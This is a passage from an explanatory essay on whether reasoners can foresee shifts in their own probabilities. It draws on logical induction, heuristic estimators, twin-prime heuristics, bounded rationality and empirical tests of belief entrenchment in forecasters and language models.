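These theorems put no bound on how long the expected shift takes to settle within a given margin, such as one percentage point. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the properties they prove hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on convergence.

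Before that day, a logical inductor's prices can be worse than the forecaster's. In one of the paper's examples, the price on day 17 is 12 cents for "φ and ψ" and 1 cent for ψ alone. The probability of φ given ψ is the first price divided by the second, which here would be 1,200%. The averaging equation depends on conditional probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a reasoner in this state.

Another of their theorems is more general. If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, in any way, the result is still a logical inductor. We could set every price on day 23 to zero, for example. Suppose some trader exploited this altered market. We could then build a trader for the original market that uses the altered prices whenever its strategy looks back at day 23. From day 24 onwards it would place the same orders as the first trader, so the values of their holdings could differ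 by at most a fixed amount. Since the first trader's gains are unlimited, the new trader's would be too. It would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

No finite record of forecasts can show whether a person's credences satisfy the logical induction criterion. Suppose every credence the person has ever announced is used as the prices for the first few thousand days, and a logical inductor sets the prices after that. The whole sequence satisfies the criterion, so the record can't prove a violation, however badly the forecasts drift. It can't prove that the credences satisfy the criterion either, because even if the prices have been sensible so far, they might be foolish forever after.

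The criterion easily allows the forecaster's planned move from 10% to 13.5%. A trader who sees it coming gains 3.5 cents per share. If he buys a million shares and sells a million bundles, he gains $35,000, which is still finite. The criterion even allows an endless series of expected shifts if they shrink fast enough. For example, shifts that start at 3.5 points and halve each time would earn him at most 7 cents per share in total.

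Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm limits each trader's gains, but the limit is too high to change this. The hundredth trader on its list, with a budget of $1, could make 3.5 cents on each of more than 10³² expected shifts before reaching the limit.

### Applying the theorems to one question

A p(doom) is a credence in a single claim, whereas the theorems concern infinite sequences of sentences. One way to apply them to a single claim φ is to repeat it, since φ, φ, φ, … is an efficiently computable sequence. The No Expected Net Update theorem then implies that the expected change in the credence in φ tends to zero.

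For a single claim, however, this guarantee is weak. Every price in a logical inductor converges, so on late enough days the price of φ hardly moves. By the time the theorem limits her expected shift to a small margin, she may have almost finished changing her mind. The theorem is more informative about the digits of pi, where each day brings a new question whose price still has a long way to go. There it keeps her from making the same kind of mistake on one new question after another. But it does not limit the mistakes she makes in the early days of thinking about one old question, which are the ones a forecaster with an unfinished argument would want to avoid.

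The better reply is that a single claim belongs to many sequences. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the sentence "this program outputs 17 when its input is 32" belongs both to the sequence of claims that the program outputs 17 on each possible input and to the sequence of claims that it outputs each possible number on input 32. What the reasoner learns about either sequence bears on the sentence they share. Similarly, the forecaster's argument is one of many she has worked through or will work through, and she may have learned how her credences usually change after a week on an argument like it.

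This is a sensible way to use experience, but the theorems don't establish when she has had enough of it. Garrabrant and colleagues express the same reservation about a sentence describing the reasoner's own price for some claim on a particular day. They write that it is "hard to say" whether the reasoner gets it right, because that depends on whether she has yet learned how such sentences relate to her prices. The forecaster would also have to decide which sequence her argument belongs to. If arguments about new technology have usually raised her credences, and arguments with many steps have usually lowered them, her prediction for a long argument about AI would depend on which sequence she chose.

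Most of a p(doom) is also not about arithmetic. The theory can accommodate some empirical questions by adding a new symbol to the language for each observation, with values that the axioms leave undecided. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting prices then predict sequences of observations at least as well, up to a constant factor, as a standard ideal method of learning from data. They also show that if the reasoner conditions on an efficiently computable sequence of new sentences that don't contradict her axioms, the result is still a logical inductor. Assuming that everything she will observe about AI companies and governments forms such a sequence is a large assumption. The theory better fits the purely logical part of her uncertainty, such as whether a conclusion follows from her premises.

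### Observers who can compute more

The expected shift that tends to zero in these theorems is the reasoner's own. Since a program calculates her prices, an observer with enough computing power could still predict them on every question by running the program ahead and reading off the price of φₙ on day m. If he did this for the digits of pi, he could buy only the 10-cent shares that were going to be worth $1, and he could keep doing so forever with no limit to his gains. This would not count as exploitation, because his strategy takes too long to compute.

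On a single question, the limit on computing power doesn't separate fair observers from unfair ones. It restricts how fast a strategy's running time can grow over an endless series of days, and a single calculation has no rate of growth. A colleague may have taken ten minutes or a year to find a flaw in the forecaster's argument, but in either case a trader could have the discovery written into its program from the start, just as it can have "day 6" written into it. Both traders count as efficient under the criterion, and neither gains more than a fixed sum from one question. The criterion therefore doesn't support the intuition that the forecaster should have found a flaw that took ten minutes to find but could be excused for missing one that took a year.

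### An ideal, or no guide at all

These limits leave room for two opposite views of what the theorems mean for a person with a forecast. On one view, they describe an ideal that people should approximate. The strongest support for this view is that Garrabrant and colleagues derived a reasoner's trust in her later beliefs from a weak assumption, that no efficiently computable strategy can take unlimited money from her. No logical inductor could keep regularly expecting its credences to rise while leaving them where they are. A person with this habit has reason to change it now, even if she will not live long enough to lose an unlimited sum.

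On the other view, the theorems have no bearing on any actual forecast. They are consistent with every finite sequence of credences, and everyone's credences form a finite sequence, so they don't require the forecaster to move from 10% to 13.5% this week or to reconsider what she expects for Friday. A logical inductor's later prices also deserve trust only because traders would exploit any lasting errors in them. The forecaster isn't running that algorithm, so her later credences may not deserve the same trust, since a week of bad sleep could affect them.

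Statisticians face a similar problem. They call an estimator consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit, and they usually want consistent estimators. But an estimator is also consistent if it returns 7 until it has a million observations and a sensible average after that. Consistency therefore can't by itself justify the estimate a method gives from twenty observations, though a lack of it is a reason to reject a method for long-run use.

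The same seems true here. The theorems give the forecaster a reason to avoid a lasting policy of ignoring the shifts she expects, but they don't settle what she should do about this one. Her reason for correcting a single gap is that a finite bet against her would, by her own numbers, lose her 3.5 cents within a week. That argument doesn't need a limit, and the theorems don't strengthen it. They do show that a reasoner doesn't have to be omniscient to approach the rule. Given enough time, a computable reasoner can come as close to it as she likes while still being unsure of countless theorems. But a rule that binds after exactly one week of thought must hold exactly at finite times, and the logical induction criterion doesn't provide such a rule.

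She can still check how well she predicts changes in her own credence, and she can do this sooner than she can check her forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices become unbiased on a series of questions if the answers to earlier questions arrive before it has to price the next one. Nobody gets such answers about human extinction. But if she writes down on Monday what she expects her credence to be on Friday, she will know on Friday how far off she was. After doing this for fifty arguments, she can see whether her credence rises, on average, more than she expected.

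Such a record is less informative if the arguments share a premise. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which all the sentences in a group are true if one remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each sentence 50%. If a group of a billion turns out to be true, her record will look terrible even though every credence was reasonable. Similarly, if the forecaster's fifty arguments all depend on whether AI systems will come to pursue goals of their own, changing her mind about that premise could raise all fifty credences at once, and she would learn little more from fifty unexpected rises than from one.

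## Rules for a finite amount of thinking

The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit, but a forecaster stops thinking after, say, a week, so a rule for her would have to apply after a definite number of steps. In one case from number theory, a reasoner who has taken one step can see that the next ones will lower her estimate, and roughly by how much.

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 29 and 31. Suppose a reasoner wants the chance that n and n + 2 are both prime, where n is a whole number picked at random near a million. About 1 in ln n numbers of that size is prime, or 1 in 13.8. If she knows of no connection between the two events, she can multiply their chances and get 1/(ln n)², or 0.524%. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) discuss this example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and call multiplying by default the *presumption of independence*.

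She then notices that n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Since all primes above 2 are odd, n + 2 is twice as likely to be prime when n is prime, so she doubles her estimate.

The prime 3 has the opposite effect. If n and n + 2 are both prime, neither is a multiple of 3. Of any three consecutive values of n, one is a multiple of 3 and another makes n + 2 a multiple, which leaves one in three. The presumption of independence allowed 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so she must multiply by (1/3) / (4/9) = 3/4. For any prime p above 2, the same reasoning gives a factor of:

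(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)²

| Primes allowed for | New factor | Product so far | Chance near a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 | 0.524% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.048% |
| 2, 3 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 0.786% |
| 2, 3, 5 | 15/16 | 1.406 | 0.737% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 35/36 | 1.367 | 0.716% |
| all | – | 1.320 | 0.692% |

The last row uses twice the product over all the odd primes, which *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) gives as about 0.66016.

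A reasoner who stops at parity but knows the formula can see that every later factor is below 1. She expects her estimate to fall by about 0.36 percentage points, so she should move to 0.692% now. If she doesn't know the limit, she can still find a range for it. Applying the same formula to every odd number above 2, prime or not, gives a product that is too low, and John Wallis's seventeenth-century formula for pi shows that this product is 2/π. Including the factor of 2 from parity, the limit is therefore above 4/π, or about 1.27, and the factor for 3 puts it below 1.5. A reasoner who has never thought about 3 foresees no fall, so a rule about foreseen shifts does not apply to her.

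The step to parity was correct, but it moved her estimate from 24% below the limit to 51% above it. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any method of estimation, however good, because valid arguments sometimes make an estimate worse. We therefore can't require every step to bring a person closer to the truth, but we can require her to use what she already knows about the steps to come.

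The factor of 1.32 agrees with the data, but nobody has proved that it is right. The presumption of independence also assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes n and n + 1, until one notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues point out that such probabilities leave out the chance of noticing a new connection. The reasoner who arrived at 0.692% has corrected for the pattern she knows, but she may still be wrong for a reason she has not thought of.

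### An estimator that takes arguments as input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, look for an exact version of this requirement. Their work is part of a programme at the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to analyse an AI system's internal workings to estimate how often it will misbehave. They study a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and outputs an estimate G(Y | Π). Like a program that checks proofs, it assesses only the arguments it is given.

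In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

Christiano and colleagues propose that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of this principle is *iterated estimation*. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it:

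G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Before it receives the proof about √101, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90, even though that estimate will turn out to be 90.5. This is the rule of zero expected shift, applied to a single quantity after any finite number of arguments. If Π′ contains the parity argument and the formula for the later primes, and Π adds the calculation for each prime, the estimator can predict that its later estimate will be below 2/(ln n)², so its present estimate must also be below that value.

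A further property, *error orthogonality*, requires errors to be uncorrelated with earlier estimates. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then for any quantities X and Y:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Logical inductors meet a similar condition in the limit. That condition also rules out the forecaster who is equally likely to end the week at 20% or 0% but thinks the right forecasts would be 15% and 5% respectively. If X is the same quantity as Y and Π₁ is the whole of Π, her average of error times credence should be zero, but it is ½ × (−0.05 × 0.20) + ½ × (0.05 × 0) = −0.005. Lowering her final forecast by a quarter would improve it, turning 20% into 15%.

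The restriction on Π₂ excludes observers that have done more work. For example, it excludes an estimator that has the proof about √101 and can predict that an estimate made without the proof will be half a point too low.

### Obstacles to an exact rule

An algorithm could satisfy iterated estimation with a trick, by recognising when it is asked to estimate its own later estimate and repeating its present one. A forecaster could do the same by always answering "the same as today" when asked what she will think on Friday. Her stated expected shift would be zero, but she would have learned nothing about how her mind changes. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how the estimator behaves in general. They also found it hard to use the property to design an estimator, because even the simplest instances of the property require the estimator to reason about its own code.

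They therefore tried replacing the estimator's own estimate of its errors with the average of its actual errors over some chosen distribution of problems. They call an estimator *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if its error times X averages to zero over that distribution. When X = 1, this means the estimator is right on average. The parity estimate fails this test for pairs near a million because it is about 50% too large.

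Combining arguments is difficult. In one of Christiano and colleagues' test problems, the answer is the sum of an enormous number of terms, and each argument adds up some of them. Choosing the right weights for a weighted sum of two such partial sums requires knowing how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that finding this number is as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. They conjecture that no other fast way of combining the sums would be accurate either. Their sampling method can estimate the overlap, but it becomes very slow when the two sums are nearly identical. Someone who combines two arguments about AI has a similar problem, because she needs to know how far they rest on the same considerations.

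Requiring accuracy can also rule out a sensible estimate. Each way of choosing one entry from every row and column of a square table of numbers gives a product, and the table's *permanent* is the sum of these products. For a table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Nobody knows a fast way to compute the permanent of a large table, but it can be estimated quickly. For this table, the row totals give an estimate of 10.5, the column totals 12, and the grand total 12.5. Multiplying the first two estimates and dividing by the third gives 10.08. Christiano and colleagues find this combination natural for tables without negative entries, but they know of no natural distribution over which its errors average zero. The accurate weighted sum of the three estimates can be negative even when no entry in the table is.

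Christiano and colleagues think the greatest weakness of accuracy is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. A forecaster has the same problem when she chooses which past arguments to compare hers with. Christiano and colleagues still believe that a good estimator should be unable to predict its errors, but they say they have no formal version of this that satisfies them.

They also leave open how an estimator should handle arguments that include only selected calculations. If Y is a sum of positive and negative terms, for example, an argument might calculate only the positive ones. The estimator could be allowed to produce an estimate that is too high, or it could be required to detect the selection. One proposal would penalise an argument for each calculation it contains. This would help people search for better arguments, but it wouldn't protect an estimator that received a bad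 one.

### Comparing estimates with samples

The Alignment Research Center has since taken up a goal that is easier to test. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes estimating a neural network's behavior at least as accurately as one could by running it on sample inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the center's researchers, explains the approach by asking whether more of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even or an odd number of prime factors.

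Suppose someone checks 100 of them and finds 60 even cases and 40 odd ones. A sampler would estimate that 60% of all the numbers are even cases. The alternative is to presume that the unchecked numbers divide equally and are unrelated to the checked ones. The 20 extra even cases then raise the estimate barely above 50%. The Center's researchers call an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones, though they admit that they have no clear definition.

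Each of these reasoners can expect, by her own estimates, no shift on average, yet they disagree by ten points about what further checking will show. For twin primes, the later corrections resemble those for 3, 5 and 7, and the formula explains why. A forecaster who has examined ten arguments and found that most raised her p(doom) has to decide whether the unexamined ones will do the same, and she needs a reason for her answer beyond the count.

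The new goal has produced results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes algorithms for simple neural networks with random weights. The algorithms use a network's weights to approximate how the values in each layer are distributed, without running the network on any input. For wide networks, they estimate the average output more efficiently than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods competitive with sampling for several other problems, including random permanents.

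These comparisons set a standard that a reasoner can meet with a finite amount of calculation. But the standard averages over random networks or random tables, so it depends on a choice of distribution. It also measures only the size of the errors, so we still lack a rule for whether the estimator could have foreseen them.

### Learning which methods to trust

A different response is to give up on finding the best answer to a single question. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider a theory that would show how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture. They write that such a theory "cannot exist". They don't prove this, but one difficulty is that the fastest program for any single question just prints the right answer, and nobody can identify that program without knowing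 the answer.

They therefore set a standard for an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives one. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall ever further short of the promises in total.

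Suppose each round offers a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to some remote binary digit of pi. An agent that always takes the digit and estimates its reward at 0.7 breaks the first requirement, because it gets only about 0.5 on average if the digits look random to it. If it lowers its estimate to 0.5 but keeps taking the digit, it breaks the second, because a hypothesis that recommends the guaranteed reward correctly predicts 0.6 every time. To meet both requirements, the agent must take the 0.6 in nearly every round.

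Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays the amount of reward it predicted and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but each receives a small allowance so that it can bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, which is far less than the known algorithm for a logical inductor needs.

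A correction for a known bias can be one of the hypotheses. If acting on it reliably brings higher rewards than the agent expects to get without it, the agent will eventually have to take it into account. But like logical induction, the theory allows any behaviour for a finite time. It also requires a reward after each decision, and a forecaster doesn't get one for an opinion about human extinction.

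### What an hour of thought is worth

A person who can't think for ever also has to decide when to stop. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) recounts that I. J. Good distinguished perfect or "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes. A chess player who is type II rational stops analysing when the likely improvement in her move is worth less than the time it would use on her clock. She may therefore rationally play a move that she would have rejected after another hour of analysis.

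Good called the probabilities such a person holds along the way *dynamic probabilities*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an argument that these cannot obey the standard axioms. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat a computation as an action whose value is how much it is expected to improve what the person does next, minus the loss from the time it takes.

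Thinking can be worthwhile even when the expected shift in the forecast is zero. The forecaster at 10% has a 30% chance of moving to 24% and a 70% chance of moving to 4%. Suppose she can take a precaution that takes 15 units of effort and is worth 100 units if the catastrophe happens. At 10% its expected benefit is only 10 units, so she wouldn't take it. She will take it only if she ends the week at 24%, in which case she gains 24 − 15 = 9 units on average. The week of thought is therefore worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 units, and she should skip it if it takes more effort than that. If the precaution took 30 units of effort, she would decline it at either forecast, and the week would have no value for this decision.

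This calculation assumes that she will think well. Good argued in 1967 that a person who maximises expected utility should always accept free and relevant information. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that this argument depends on her being certain that she will respond by conditioning on the information, and that without this certainty rationality may require her to refuse it. The same can be true of thinking. The forecaster who will end at 20% or 0%, when 15% or 5% would be right, would turn down a precaution costing 17 units today. If she thinks for a week, she has an even chance of ending at 20% and buying the precaution, although as she judges it now, it would then be worth only 15 units. She would therefore lose one unit on average, even if the thinking itself used no resources.

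### When a correction is cheap

Adopting a foreseen shift often takes much less work than the thinking that would produce it. In the variant of the running example, the forecaster is at 10%, but she can work out with two multiplications and an addition that she expects to end at 13.5%. Suppose she trusts the later figures and the precaution costs 12 units. She would decline it at 10%, but at 13.5% it is worth 1.5 units more than it costs, so a minute's arithmetic changes her decision before she has started on the argument. Similarly, the twin-prime reasoner can use one formula instead of making an endless series of corrections.

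However, the pattern has to fit the question. If the two numbers differ by 6 instead of 2, parity again doubles the estimate. But n + 6 is a multiple of 3 exactly when n is, so the factor for 3 is (2/3) / (4/9) = 3/2, and the product rises to 3. The factors for the later primes are the same as before, and the limit is about 2.64. A reasoner who stopped at parity and lowered her estimate because that was right for twin primes would have moved it in the wrong direction.

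Now suppose the difference is a long even number g, far smaller than n, which she has not yet tried to divide by anything. G has a one in three chance of being a multiple of 3, in which case her estimate should rise by half. Otherwise it should fall by a quarter. The average factor is 1/3 × 3/2 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 1, so her expected shift is zero. The same is true for every larger prime. Testing whether a prime divides g is certain to change her estimate, but she can't know the direction until she has done the division, so until then she should stay at 2/(ln n)².

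She can still judge which divisions are worth doing. Dividing by 3 will raise her estimate by 50% or lower it by 25%. Dividing by 101 will raise it by 1%, which is unlikely, or lower it by 0.01%. If each division takes the same effort, she should probably stop after the first few primes, because further divisions would change her estimate too little to justify the effort.

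## Tests of whether reasoning shifts stated probabilities predictably

The twin-prime reasoner can use a formula to predict which way her next steps will move her estimate, but nobody has such a formula for forecasts about AI. Researchers can still ask language models and people for a probability before and after they think, and check whether anything known at the start predicts the change. One revision is weak evidence that the change was predictable, because a forecaster who moves from 10% to 24% may have had good reason to expect no change on average, so the tests pool revisions from many questions.

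These tests measure how probabilities change, which may differ from how the reasoner expects them to change. The mathematician manipulated by a troll expects no shift at any step, but someone who kept a record of her credences could learn to predict the next shift. A reasoner can therefore fail the tests without foreseeing any shift. But if a simple rule such as "add three points" would have predicted her revisions, she could have applied it before she started thinking.

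### Predicting a revision from the starting credence

One test fits a straight line to the revisions:

revision = intercept + slope × starting credence

If the credences form a martingale, the average revision is zero at every starting credence, so the slope and the intercept should both be close to zero. Suppose instead that the slope is 0.04 and the intercept is −2 points. Then, on average, credences that start at 90% rise by 1.6 points, those that start at 10% fall by 1.6 points, and those that start at 50% do not change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern *belief entrenchment*, a systematic tendency to revise towards the side one already favours. The paper's Martingale Score is the slope of this line.

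The slope alone doesn't detect a uniform shift. If every credence rises by 3.5 points, the slope is zero and the intercept is 3.5 points. The forecaster who expects to drift from 10% to 13.5% is worried about this kind of shift, and a Martingale Score of zero doesn't rule it out.

A positive slope, like the bets on the forecaster's later credence, doesn't show whether her earlier or later credence is mistaken. Thinking may have moved her from an overly cautious first answer to one that her information supports, or it may only have made her more stubborn.

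### Comparing movement with uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin propose a test based on a different consequence of the martingale property. They measure the *movement* of a credence as the sum of its squared changes, and the *uncertainty* of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the credences form a martingale, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

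In the running example, the forecaster moves from 10% to either 24% or 4%, so her expected movement is 0.3 × 0.14² + 0.7 × 0.06² = 0.0084. Her uncertainty is 0.09 now and will be 0.0816 on average at the end of the week, so the expected reduction is also 0.0084. In the variant, where failure takes her only to 9%, the expected movement is about 0.006, but her uncertainty rises by about 0.022 on average. That rise counts as a negative reduction, so the expected movement exceeds the expected reduction by about 0.028.

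A little algebra explains this excess. For a single change from p to q:

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

In the variant, p is 0.1 and the average q is 0.135, which gives −0.8 × −0.035 = 0.028. The excess is positive when credences drift towards 50% and negative when they drift away from it. At 50% the first factor is zero, so the test can't detect any shift from there. Like the slope, the test can also miss a shift in a common direction. If credences of 10% and 90% both tend to rise by 3.5 points, the first moves towards 50% and the second away from it, so the effects cancel. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding a drift towards one particular answer.

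The test is more useful for recognising certain biases in how people update their beliefs. In the simple situations that Augenblick and Rabin model, beliefs move too much when people overreact to each new signal or neglect their earlier beliefs, and too little when people underreact or give their earlier beliefs too much weight.

### What a single record can reveal

Since uncertainty can't fall below zero, a coherent forecaster at 10% should expect her future movement to total at most 0.09, however much she later learns. Augenblick and Rabin use this to show that a coherent forecaster's record starting at 10% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. Each jump between 10% and 50% adds 0.16, so eleven such jumps in a single record would be strong evidence that her credences are not a martingale. The limit is cautious, so the true threshold is probably lower.

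No similar test works for a record of many small steps. Suppose an observer gives a politician a 50% chance of winning an election, which he will win unless he blunders first. Each day without a blunder raises that chance slightly. If he never blunders, the observer's record will contain only small rises. This happens half the time, even though her expected shift was zero every day.

For AI timelines, a record of forecasts is even weaker evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be very probable for some coherent person if we know nothing else about her beliefs. One also needs to know how spread out her distribution is, because the expected sum of squared shifts in her mean date equals the expected reduction in variance. A forecaster with a standard deviation of ten years has a variance of 100, and four shifts of five years would account for all of it.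 The rule applies to the mean date, not the median.

Pooling many revisions gives a stronger test, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main statistical test only when the squared changes add up to at least 3. At 0.0084 a week, the forecaster would need about 357 weeks of thought, or nearly seven years.

Passing the test doesn't show that someone thinks well. A person who completely ignores an argument passes, because her credences match those of a coherent person who never heard it. Even someone who never changes any forecast passes, because her movement, uncertainty reduction, slope and intercept are all zero.

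Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts by more than three thousand people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and those whose credences moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as their reduction in uncertainty justified, once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The forecasters were following the news, so their excess movement could have come from how they read it, how they thought about it or both.

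Random error in the recorded credences also creates excess movement, because a report that is too high today tends to be followed by a lower one. An independent error with a standard deviation of five points adds 0.005 to the expected excess at each step, which is more than half the movement in the forecaster's whole week. But Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random error could explain the forecasters' 20% only if, for a true credence of 50%, 95% of the reports were spread over a range almost 50 points wide.

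### Language models that reason in steps

Language models are easier to study than people, because a researcher can cut them off from the news and make them think about thousands of questions. He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They used three kinds of question:

- *Forecasting* questions came from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, and concerned events that happened after the models' training data ended.
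- *Value questions* came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them.
- *Paper review* questions asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a submitted paper.

The models reasoned either by *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, or by *debate*, in which two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers. He and colleagues gave the models no special instruction, told them to consider that they might be wrong, or told them to argue only for their existing belief. Chain of thought was tested in 54 setups, covering six models, three kinds of question and three instruction conditions, and the slope was positive in 51 of them.

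The averages below are simple averages of the slopes that He and colleagues published. Brackets show how many slopes are positive and significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

| Questions | Chain of thought: average slope | Positive slopes | Debate: average slope | Positive slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 (15) | −0.010 | 6 of 18 (0) |
| Value questions | 0.102 | 18 of 18 (18) | 0.072 | 17 of 18 (4) |
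| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 (15) | 0.143 | 18 of 18 (11) |

He and colleagues give a higher chain-of-thought average for paper review, 0.086, which matches their table only if the three negative slopes are treated as positive. All three came from runs where they told the model to argue for its existing belief. That instruction should have increased entrenchment, and it is unclear why it did the opposite.

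Each slope describes a single step of reasoning. If the line crosses zero at 50%, a slope of 0.037 would move a forecast of 70% to about 70.7% in one step. If the same slope applied at every step, the forecast would reach about 79% after ten steps. He et al. also warn that the bias may accumulate. They report only the slopes, so we don't know where the lines cross zero or whether the models' credences also shifted in a common direction.

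Telling a model to be critical of its own opinion made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction, well within the margin of error. Debate gave mixed results. He et al. conclude from a regression on all the data that debate reduces entrenchment. On forecasting questions, debate seems to have removed it. On paper review, however, most slopes were larger in debate than in chain of thought.

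He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, which they measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. On forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For chain of thought, the fitted line gives a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero, and worse than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. They acknowledge that they didn't establish this link for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to judge accuracy against.

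They take the link as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy. But the link could also arise because some setups push probabilities towards 0% and 100% for other reasons, and extreme probabilities score very badly when they are wrong. The reasoning still had some value despite entrenchment, since the models' revisions tended slightly towards the right answer across the experiments.

### Whose credence the judge measures

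The probabilities in these experiments come from a second model, usually GPT-4o, which reads each piece of reasoning and gives a probability after each step. He and colleagues call this model the judge, and they use it because they consider models' own stated probabilities unreliable. They instruct it to give its own assessment of the question as an independent observer. The scores therefore show how far the text would move a reader, which may differ from how far the writing model's own probability moved. Another model's argument is also a new observation for the reader.

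Independent random errors in the judge's scores would lower the slope, for the same reason that they create excess movement. Suppose a model's true credences have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions and never change, while the judge's errors have a standard deviation of five points. The measured slope would then be −25/(625 + 25), or about −0.038. Errors of this kind could cancel out an entrenchment as large as the average on forecasting questions, but because they lower the slope, they can't explain why nearly all the slopes are positive.

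A more serious error by the judge could explain the positive slope. The judge receives all the steps at once, and although it is told to score each step using only that step and the earlier ones, it may be influenced by the later ones. Suppose a model starts at 50% on every question and is equally likely to end at 60% or 40%. If the judge has seen the ending and scores the start as 51% when the model ends at 60% and 49% when it ends at 40%, the higher starting score will always precede a rise. The slope will then be positive even though the model's revisions are unpredictable. With starting credences spread over the whole range, this effect would be much smaller, but the slopes to be explained are also small.

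He and his colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. They conclude that judge bias is very unlikely to explain their results. But the people did the task the same way as the models, so agreement between them doesn't rule out an error that the task itself encourages. Scoring each step before revealing the next would rule out such an error.

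The three kinds of question also differ in how close they come to testing reflection alone. The paper-review prompts include information about the submission, so a model may revise its forecast partly because it has absorbed that information. The other two kinds come closer, because He and colleagues gave the models only the question and no way to search for evidence, leaving them to rely on what they had learned in training. A model may recall a relevant fact while reasoning, but so does a person who spends a week thinking. In debate, the opponent is a copy of the same model, so it knows nothing more about the world.

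### A model that reads its own answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, use multiple-choice questions so that they don't need a judge. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, so the researchers can read its probability for each answer directly. They asked a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one long text, where it could see all its previous answers. Those answers were random draws from the model's own probabilities, so they contained no information about the world.

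If the model's credences formed a martingale, its probability for each answer would stay the same on average over many runs. Kim and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a sequence of answers to a common-sense question, its average probabilities drifted noticeably for about the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for a martingale but not sufficient, because shifts in opposite directions after different histories can cancel out. They therefore also measured how far the model's next prediction was from its average later predictions after particular sequences of answers. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B and a second small model, OLMo-3-7B, on 50 questions from three standard tests.

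The averages don't necessarily settle on a more accurate answer. On the common-sense test, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when Kim and colleagues asked it directly, but only 50% of the time when they took its answer from the long sequence. Placing five answers from ordinary runs at the start of the sequence removed most of the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Some of the early drift may therefore come from the unusual task of answering one question repeatedly.

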